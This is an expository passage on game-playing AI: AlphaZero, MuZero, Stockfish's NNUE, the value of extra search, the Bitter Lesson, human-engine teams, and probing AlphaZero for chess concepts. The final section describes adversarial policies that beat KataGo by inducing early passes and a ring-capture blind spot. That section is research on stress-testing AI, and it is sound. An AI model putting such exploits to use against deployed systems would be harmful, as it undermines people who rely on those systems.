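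After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee, while running on much less hardware. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games, which had been a useful starting point for AlphaGo. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but it played worse.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

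AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, to shogi (Japanese chess, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own) and to Go. DeepMind removed steps that depended on the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws and kept almost all settings the same for the three games. The method worked for all three, but each game needed its own trained network. A network built for an 8-by-8 chessboard can't take a Go board as input.

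The opponent in chess was Stockfish 8, a free program that used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function made by people. For each game, Silver and colleagues ran a 100-game match at one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

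AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. The full nine-hour chess run produced 44 million games, and a person reviewing one a minute without sleeping would need about 84 years to finish. People could still stop the training or test the program at any time, but they could not follow what it was learning game by game.

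In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, or 4.8 million and 4.2 billion over a one-minute move. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" and compare it with Shannon's type B strategy. AlphaZero does resemble human players in searching selectively, but 4.8 million positions is far more than any grandmaster considers.

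Silver and colleagues also suggest why neural networks had previously done badly with alpha-beta search. A network sometimes makes a large error in evaluating a position. Alpha-beta search uses minimax, which picks out extreme values, so one such error can pass up the tree and determine the move. AlphaZero's search averages many estimates, so errors tend to cancel out.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, criticised the fixed minute per move because his team had put a lot of work into letting the program choose when to spend more time on a move. He also thought that its transposition table, which stores earlier results for reuse, was far too small. The table had 1 gigabyte for 64 threads, enough for roughly 100 million entries, so at 70 million positions a second Stockfish would have begun overwriting earlier results within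 seconds. The version of Stockfish used was about a year old and had no opening book. The two programs also ran on such different hardware that nobody could say what an equal contest would be.

DeepMind answered most of these points in *Science* in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes for its table and access to endgame tablebases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

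The objections had some merit. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, equivalent to a lead of about 100 rating points, but 57.5% in the second, equivalent to about 52. It still won 155 games and lost 6 in the second match, so it was clearly stronger under those conditions. The question of hardware remained, and DeepMind never released the program. Leela Chess Zero, a similar program built by volunteers, provided independent support. In 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running online tournament for chess programs.

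### What MuZero learned without the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules to search, because it used exact code to work out the position after each move it considered. Few practical problems come with such code. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the code with a learned model in MuZero, a program they described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

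MuZero has three learned parts. The first converts what the program observes, such as a Go board or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward, such as points scored. The third takes a hidden state and estimates the best moves and the eventual outcome, much like AlphaZero's network. To look three moves ahead, MuZero uses the first part once and then the second part three times. Its search method is close to AlphaZero's.

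To train its model, MuZero takes a sequence of actions from a game it has already played and runs the model through five of them. It then compares the model's predictions with the moves the search chose, the rewards received and how the game turned out. The model's hidden states only have to contain whatever helps to predict good moves, values and rewards, so they need not record where the pieces are.

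MuZero still got some information about the rules from the actual game, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the result at the end. Inside the search, however, it had no list of legal moves and no code for captures or checkmate, so it had to learn to disregard impossible moves.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules, even though MuZero's searches in training had taken only about a tenth of a second. MuZero also learned 57 Atari games, which AlphaZero could not have attempted without a simulator, and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous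 play, and its median score was about seven times that of human testers.

MuZero's learned model predicted a single next state for each action, so it could not represent chance. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker. Longer searches helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, possibly because the model was less accurate for Atari.

MuZero's searches are also harder to inspect than AlphaZero's. Anyone who wants to know why AlphaZero chose a move can set up a position from its search on a board. MuZero's hidden states are only numbers that need not correspond to a real position. Michie wanted programs to store their knowledge in terms that people use, and MuZero performed so well partly because it didn't have to do this.

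### Stockfish adopts a small network

In 2017 Silver and colleagues reported that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with those using faster, handmade evaluation functions. That changed in 2020, when the Stockfish developers added a neural network small and fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Yu Nasu had invented the design, called NNUE, for shogi in 2018, and another Japanese programmer, Hisayori Noda, adapted it for Stockfish.

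The speed comes from avoiding repeated work. The network has about 40,000 possible inputs for each side, each representing a king's square combined with another piece and its square. Only about 30 can be active at once. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which adds up a stored list of 256 numbers for each active input. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for the knight on g1 and adds the one for the knight on f3. It keeps the rest of the sum and then runs the remaining layers, which are tiny. A king move changes so many inputs that the program has to recalculate the sum, but these moves are less common in the search.

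The network learned from millions of positions that Stockfish itself had scored with a search of moderate depth. As in AlphaGo Zero's training, a quick evaluation learned to imitate the result of a slower search. The network reduced the number of positions Stockfish examined per second, but in the developers' tests the better evaluation raised its rating by roughly 80 to 100 points overall.

Late in 2020 Stockfish, now using a neural network to evaluate positions, beat Leela Chess Zero in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero's success had cast doubt on the old belief that alpha-beta search was the best method for chess, but alpha-beta regained the lead once it was combined with a learned evaluation function.

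## 2017 to 2024: measuring what extra search is worth

Stockfish got stronger when it switched to a slower but better evaluation function, which shows that positions per second is a poor measure of strength. To measure the value of speed, experimenters have to vary the amount of search and keep the rest of the program the same. DeepMind did this for Go in 2017, and others later did it for chess and a smaller game called Hex.

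### AlphaGo Zero without its search

The simplest way to test what search added to AlphaGo Zero was to switch the search off. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They trained a large version of the program on 29 million games of self-play over 40 days, then entered two forms of it in an internal tournament. One searched for five seconds per move, while the other played the move its network rated most probable, without looking ahead.

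| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the version that searched with 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion.

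The test compares no search with five seconds of search, so it doesn't show what a sixth second would add, but it does allow a rough estimate of the average gain per doubling of search. A smaller network ran 1,600 trial lines in 0.4 seconds. At that rate, it would run 20,000 in five seconds, which is a little over 14 doublings from a single line, so each doubling adds about 150 points on average. The larger network in the test was probably slower, which would make the average somewhat higher.

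The network's own strength also came from search, because it had learned by imitating the results of earlier searches. The 2,130 points therefore measure only what search added during play.

### Stockfish 8 on slower and slower computers

*Measuring hardware overhang*, an experiment from August 2020, tested how old a computer could be and still play chess at Garry Kasparov's level with a modern program. Hardware overhang means that computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a program good enough to use them. If such a program appears, it can run immediately on many existing machines.

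The experimenter played about 10,000 games with Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and some older programs, varying how many positions it could examine. He then converted these numbers of positions into processor speeds, and matched the speeds to years. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at about the speed of a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. It needed between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing power that older programs did, a reduction equivalent to a little over ten years of hardware progress.

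In July 2021 the same experimenter repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and gave the full results. Each row in the table below uses one-sixteenth as much search as the row above it.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

The same sixteenfold cut in search reduces playing strength nine times as much at the bottom of the range as at the top. The figures are noisy, since the first comparison used only 100 games, but the overall pattern is too large to be explained by noise.

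This time the experimenter used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor benchmarks, and the estimated date for reaching Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary chess programs on personal computers reached that level around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years.

These dates are uncertain. Interpolating between the full results gives about 80,000 positions a move for a rating of 2,850. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists a 386 processor from 1989 at 1,000 positions a second, so it would need 80 seconds, less than the three minutes allowed for a tournament move. That would put the date eight years earlier. The experimenter warned that the speeds given for each year could be off by a factor of a few. Stockfish 8 also had to be recompiled for very old processors, which had far less memory than the test allowed, and ratings from games between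 programs may not match human ratings. It's reasonable to conclude that a home computer of the mid-1990s would have been enough, but the evidence isn't precise enough to name the year.

How quickly the gains shrink also depends on the program. In a similar test of Houdini 3, doubling the search still added 70 points up to about 4 million positions a move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, did worse on slow hardware and needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000.

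### Hex and the price of training

A programmer can use a faster computer for more training as well as more search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one replaces the other.

Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are short and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training, and played them against each other in about 700 million games. He set the top of the rating scale using a separate program that plays perfectly on these boards.

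In Hex, between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 rating points. Doubling it added about 150, enough to win roughly 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest wins. A player with two draws beats a player with one two-thirds of the time, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Perhaps extra computation gives a Hex program more strategies to pick from, but Jones admits the match could be a coincidence.

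Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9-by-9 board needed 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much as a 3-by-3 board.

To measure how much search training can replace, Jones took networks trained for the 9-by-9 board and let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a network that needed 64 positions per move would need only about four after ten times the training. The reduction stops at one position per move, the smallest possible search.

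A developer pays for training once but pays for search on every move. Suppose the original training cost as much as searching a million moves. Training ten times as much adds the cost of searching nine million more moves and cuts the search on each move to one-fifteenth, so it pays for itself after about 9.6 million moves. Extra search is therefore much cheaper for a program that plays a few matches, but extra training soon becomes cheaper for one that runs in many copies all day.

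Jones had expected search to need far less compute than training for the same gain. He explains the result by saying that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might come up.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed some of this data. The search used in training was fixed at 64 positions, and only search during play varied. A smooth curve fitted to results from smaller searches accurately predicted how strong play would be with larger ones. However, these curves are S-shaped and flatten as play approaches perfection.

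The exact rates probably don't carry over to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that when similar programs were trained on Connect Four and Pentago, their strength rose with training computation much more slowly than in Jones's data. The difference could come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both the depth and width of his networks, while the later work kept depth constant. Hex on a 9-by-9 board is also a small problem. A program can learn to play it almost perfectly in under three hours on a single graphics card.

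### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without looking ahead at all.

Researchers collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million adjustable weights to predict these estimates. The transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't generate the opponent's replies.

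The network earned a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. And a chess master who looked at the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably.

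The network had one weakness that search would have fixed. When several moves all look certain to win, it doesn't favor the quickest, so it may switch between plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by using Stockfish, which gave the program a little help from search even during play. If the network's top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

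Most of the help came earlier, in the labels. Producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running on its own, or about 24 years. The network depends on those searches because it stores an approximation of them, which it can reuse in new positions with little computation.

The approximation also falls short of the original. In a tournament among programs, search still made a large difference:

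| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 transformer and Stockfish 16, its teacher | 2,299 | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the figures compare each program's value network alone with a search of 400 simulations per move. In every row, search adds between 400 and 500 points. Leela's network was stronger than the transformer even without search, but it too had learned from self-play games in which the program searched.

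Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a bigger network would close the gap to Stockfish, but they think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search, which improved along with the network, while the chess transformer's teacher stayed the same.

### What a machine a thousand times faster can see

The effective branching factor is the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work, after pruning. If it is b, a machine that runs S times faster can search log S / log b plies deeper in the same time. For a thousandfold speedup:

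| Effective branching factor | Extra plies |
|---|---|
| 35 (every legal move in chess) | 1.9 |
| 6 (alpha-beta with perfect move ordering) | 3.9 |
| 2 (much heavier pruning) | 10 |

The last row follows from 2^10 = 1,024, so a machine about a thousand times faster can search ten plies deeper. Ten plies is a lot in a chess game but a small gain for such a large increase in speed. Searching another ten plies deeper would require a machine about a million times faster than the original.

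Self-play experiments after Belle's suggested that extra plies can also lose value as a program improves. In the full Stockfish 8 results, increasing the search about a thousandfold, from 17,100 positions a move to 17.5 million, added 863 points, but the last doubling added only 14. If later doublings added no more, another thousandfold increase would add at most 140 points. Chess itself may be part of the reason, because two very strong players usually draw, and once a program rarely makes a losing mistake, extra search has few left to prevent.

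Speed still matters. In Hex, a program with twice the computation of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time, whether both are weak or strong, up to the limit of perfect play. The gain from each doubling is steady, but each requires twice as much added computation as the one before. Whether the next doubling is affordable depends largely on how fast computing is getting cheaper.

### The Bitter Lesson and the replies to it

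Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the learning from trial and reward that AlphaZero used), based his widely read essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) on the falling price of computation. He argues that researchers plan as though the computing power available to them will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but it later limits the program, and someone overtakes it with a general method that can use far more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of more computation without limit.

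*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) supports him with data on chess programs over the decades. Factors other than computing power, such as better algorithms, accounted for only 12% of the variation in their ratings. But newer programs usually had both better algorithms and faster computers, so a statistical comparison over time may attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to computing power.

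The Stockfish 8 test separates the effects of software and hardware by running new software on old machines, where better software was worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power. Sutton's essay gives no figure for the value of clever algorithms, but *Measuring hardware overhang* says he put it at a factor of two or less and presents the test result as evidence against him. The test also found that the newer program's advantage shrinks on the slowest machines, so algorithms and hardware increase each other's value. It therefore makes little sense to divide the credit for chess progress into fixed shares.

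Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within days with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity is still necessary but has moved elsewhere. People designed the structure of the standard image-recognition networks so that an object counts as the same wherever it appears in the picture. They also choose the network's layout and training procedure, and put knowledge into the labels on the training data. Brooks adds that chips are improving more slowly than before, that only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs, and that a self-driving car uses about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain.

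Game programs provide good evidence for his point about structure. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same AlphaGo Zero games and gave each the same search and five seconds a move. Changing the type of layers added over 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's transformer, which is similar in size to theirs, plays better with less computation because of adaptations specific to chess.

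Sutton can accept much of this. Search and learning are algorithms that people invented, and he objects to building in conclusions about a subject, such as how much an isolated pawn weakens a position. AlphaGo Zero's layers have no Go strategy built into them. The Leela team's chess-specific design is harder to reconcile with his argument, although he does say that built-in knowledge helps in the short run. He was right about evaluation functions, where learned values replaced nearly everything that grandmasters had contributed. The essay is much weaker as advice to spend less effort on design, because a good design can improve performance as much as several years of faster chips.

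### Does clock speed show how fast an AI thinks?

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from January 2024, explains why comparing chip speeds with neuron speeds doesn't show that language models think millions of times faster than we do. The clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons fire between 1 and 100 times a second, and some people conclude from this that AI systems think that much faster.

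A language model mainly multiplies large tables of numbers. On the chips of the time, a multiplication that used the hardware efficiently took at least 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before. Each token, which is a word or part of a word, therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. The model can't start the next token until it has this one, so it produces about 50 a second. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, so each token takes about 28 million ticks.

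Fifty tokens a second is roughly 20 words a second. A person typing quickly manages about one, so the model is about 20 times faster. When multiplying two whole numbers, a computer is more like ten billion times faster than a person, so a single figure for "thinking speed" can't describe both tasks. A chip can also handle many requests at once, but this doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

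In the discussion below the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that specialised circuits could run a model about a million times faster than the brain, at enormous cost. The essay's author called this speculative, partly because signals need time to cross so much hardware. The limit of 50 tokens a second therefore depended on the chips and models used.

Output speed also depends on quality, since a model with fewer layers writes faster but worse. A fairer comparison is the time a model and a person each take to complete the same task equally well, including failed attempts and checking. Suppose a model drafts a solution in one minute, a person needs five minutes to check each draft, and one draft in twenty is right. A correct solution then takes 20 × 6 = 120 minutes on average. Someone who could solve the problem alone in an hour would finish sooner, even though the model writes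 each draft in a sixtieth of that time.

One participant proposed that once a machine can do a task as well as a person, it can always do it faster. Chess in 1997 is a counterexample, because home computers could have matched the best players only by taking far more time per move than people did. The rule seems true mostly because people don't usually say a machine can do something until it can do it in a reasonable time.

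By this measure, Deep Blue was hardly faster than Kasparov. It examined over 100 million positions a second, but it played under the same match clock and needed that time to play about as well as he did. Stockfish 8 needs about 80,000 positions per move to reach his rating, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists a 2021 desktop processor at 71 million positions a second. At that speed, Stockfish 8 would need about a thousandth of a second per move, making it more than 100,000 times faster than a player who takes three minutes. If it used the whole three minutes, it would search only about 17 plies deeper, assuming an effective branching factor of 2.

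## 1998 to 2026: what human experts could still add, learn and find wrong

Programs like Stockfish play far better than any person, and anyone who works with one has to judge its moves. Chess and Go players have tried to do this in several ways. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether people can supervise a program that is better than they are, because games end in a clear result.

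### Playing with a computer's help

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, the idea was that programs would calculate tactics and check moves, while people would supply strategy and long-term plans. Kasparov played the first match that June, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. By his own account, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Both computers caught tactical oversights, so his own tactical skill gave him less of an advantage.

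In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names the winners as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398 on the US scale. Using three computers, they beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Without computers, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about half a percent of the points against a grandmaster rated 2600.

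In a 2010 essay quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a good working method mattered more than strong players or fast machines. He also wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

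To judge such claims, we need to separate two kinds of benefit. A team shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone. It shows synergy only if it also does better than the machine alone:

synergy = team's score − the higher of the person's score and the machine's score

Suppose a player scores 10% against some set of opponents, an engine scores 70%, and the two together score 68%. Together they do far better than the player alone, but two percentage points worse than the engine alone. The 2005 result is clear evidence of augmentation, but to establish synergy we would also need a score for the same three computers playing without the winning pair.

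*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that in freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of humans and machines outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Its experiment replaced the person with Maia, a program that imitates human play, and paired it with the engine Leela. In principle, choosing well between their moves could produce much stronger play. A network with no chess expertise learned to make this choice better than a chess expert did. So even if a weaker partner can improve a team's play, a person may not be the best judge of when to use its moves.

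Comparing individual moves would give more data than a few tournament results, but it requires another engine to judge them. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan notes that Stockfish's scores for the same position run 50–60% higher than those of Rybka, an older engine. He therefore converts both to the average result that players achieve from such positions. This puts the engines on one scale, but an engine can still underrate good moves, and the moves it underrates are the ones a human partner is supposed to contribute.

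*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that Kasparov saw the human role shrink to "quality control" as engines improved. People still set the broad strategic goals, but their job was increasingly to check that the computer's moves fitted those goals. None of this evidence shows what year the human partner stopped helping.

### Correspondence chess

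Correspondence players have days to choose each move, and their international federation allows them to use engines. If people can still improve on an engine's choices, they should have the best chance here.

Before engines were strong, the best correspondence players won by large margins. Hans Berliner finished the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards, a later champion, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that as late as 1996 the available engines were too weak to affect play much. Since then, draws have become the usual result. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence league, show that 75% of games were drawn in the 25th world championship final and 93% in the 30th.

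Edwards won the 32nd final, which ran from 2020 to 2022, on tie-breaks with two wins and 14 draws. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post, counts 119 draws in 136 games. One player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Only four of the 120 games played without him had a winner. Even if the more skilful player won all four, the more skilful players would have scored only 51.7% across those 120 games, equivalent to a lead of about 12 rating points.

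In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards says that people inspired and directed the new ideas and long-term manoeuvres in his games, and that computers only checked them. He doesn't accept that the best computer simply won, and he thinks engines still plan badly in fixed structures, where the pawns are locked in place. Each player played each opponent once, so at least one of his two wins came against someone other than Bock. But one or two wins are too few to show whether he won because of his planning, and he also had very powerful computers.

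The draw rate is also limited evidence because it comes from games between assisted players. Nobody entered an engine alone with the same hardware and time. If chess is a draw with good play, an engine alone might also draw nearly every game, leaving a human partner nothing to add. In the next final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws, according to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023). One member wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the only win came from a player miscopying an engine's move.

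In the 32nd final, these players had 50 days for every ten moves, an average of five days a move. If they rarely improved on the engine, it was because they couldn't tell which of its moves to change, not because they lacked time.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

People may also be able to learn what the program knows. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess ideas in the network, although it had learned without human games.

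AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict from one list whether a concept applies, such as whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen. A probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. If a probe does well on the trained network but badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, training has made that information easy to read.

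They repeated this at every stage of the network and for snapshots taken throughout training, using parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 concepts of their own. Many of the concepts became readable, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In a separate test, they worked out what value the network effectively gave each piece, and after 128,000 steps these values were close to the ones beginners learn.

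Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between successive snapshots before seeing these results. He thought the snapshot at 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces, and that later improvement came mainly from understanding attacks on the king. The probes found the concepts in the same order.

But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move. The researchers left most of the patterns they found in the later stages unexplained. They also studied the network without its search, so their account covers only part of how AlphaZero plays.

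Some of what a program learns may also be an accident of training. Strong players consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, about equally good. In two of the four training runs that McGrath and colleagues examined, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave the other reply nearly as much. Someone who studied only one run could easily have mistaken the network's preference for a discovery about chess.

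### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). To identify candidate concepts, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and found patterns in the network's internal numbers that separated the two.

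They then filtered the candidates. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second step removed the 27.1% of the remaining candidates that fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

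Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
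| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles before the lessons to 47% afterward. In one puzzle, one grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

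Other lessons failed. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, but stayed the same on three and fell on two. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before a lesson that involved putting space ahead of material, but missed its move in a new puzzle afterward. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the published version gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

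The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think top players are less prone to this. Teaching other grandmasters with random AlphaZero positions would test that possibility. The researchers ran that comparison on their machine student, which learned much less from random positions.

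Still, the method avoided the problem that stopped the masters in Toronto, who had a table of correct moves but no way to learn from it. The grandmasters learned from a few well-chosen examples, without being given a name or description for any concept, so some of AlphaZero's knowledge may fit within Michie's human window even if nobody can put it into words.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

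The evidence from Go covers many more people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate over 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), uses such a measure. If the program's best move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the gap is 3 points. Across nearly a million moves, the average gap was 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is small, but winners had the smaller gap, as expected if it measures quality of play, so the measure reflects more than similarity to a machine.

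The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of players' moves stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more.

Professionals could have achieved this by memorising openings, so Shin and colleagues also looked at later moves. After about 20 moves, a game has usually reached a position neither player has seen before, so they have no memorised answer to recall. Decisions improved for moves 21 to 60 as well, which suggests that players had learned something more general.

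The timing could still be a coincidence, but the review describes a natural experiment that suggests otherwise. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did improve. Few professionals are likely to be in the army at once, so this is supporting evidence rather than proof.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* reports that players gained little from seeing AlphaGo's moves and more once tools showed them a program's reasoning, such as its estimates and the continuations it considered. Like the grandmasters, they seem to have learned from seeing what a move leads to. But players who learn to choose moves as a program does may also pick up its mistakes, and a program that shares those mistakes won't detect them.

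### The programs that beat KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program that uses AlphaZero's basic method, is much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

Unlike in self-play, the attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This required running the network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights.

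The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker.

The new one found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, gradually surrounds the ring, and captures all of it because KataGo doesn't defend in time. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate also lagged behind its mistake against Lee Sedol, but only by about eight moves.

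More search helped surprisingly little. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule; a visit is one trial line in its search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo would need over an hour per move on a good home computer to make 10 million visits. The attacker used 600 visits and, apart from its attack, played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

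Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned the strategy. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have since used the same idea against several Go programs.

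### How well the defences held

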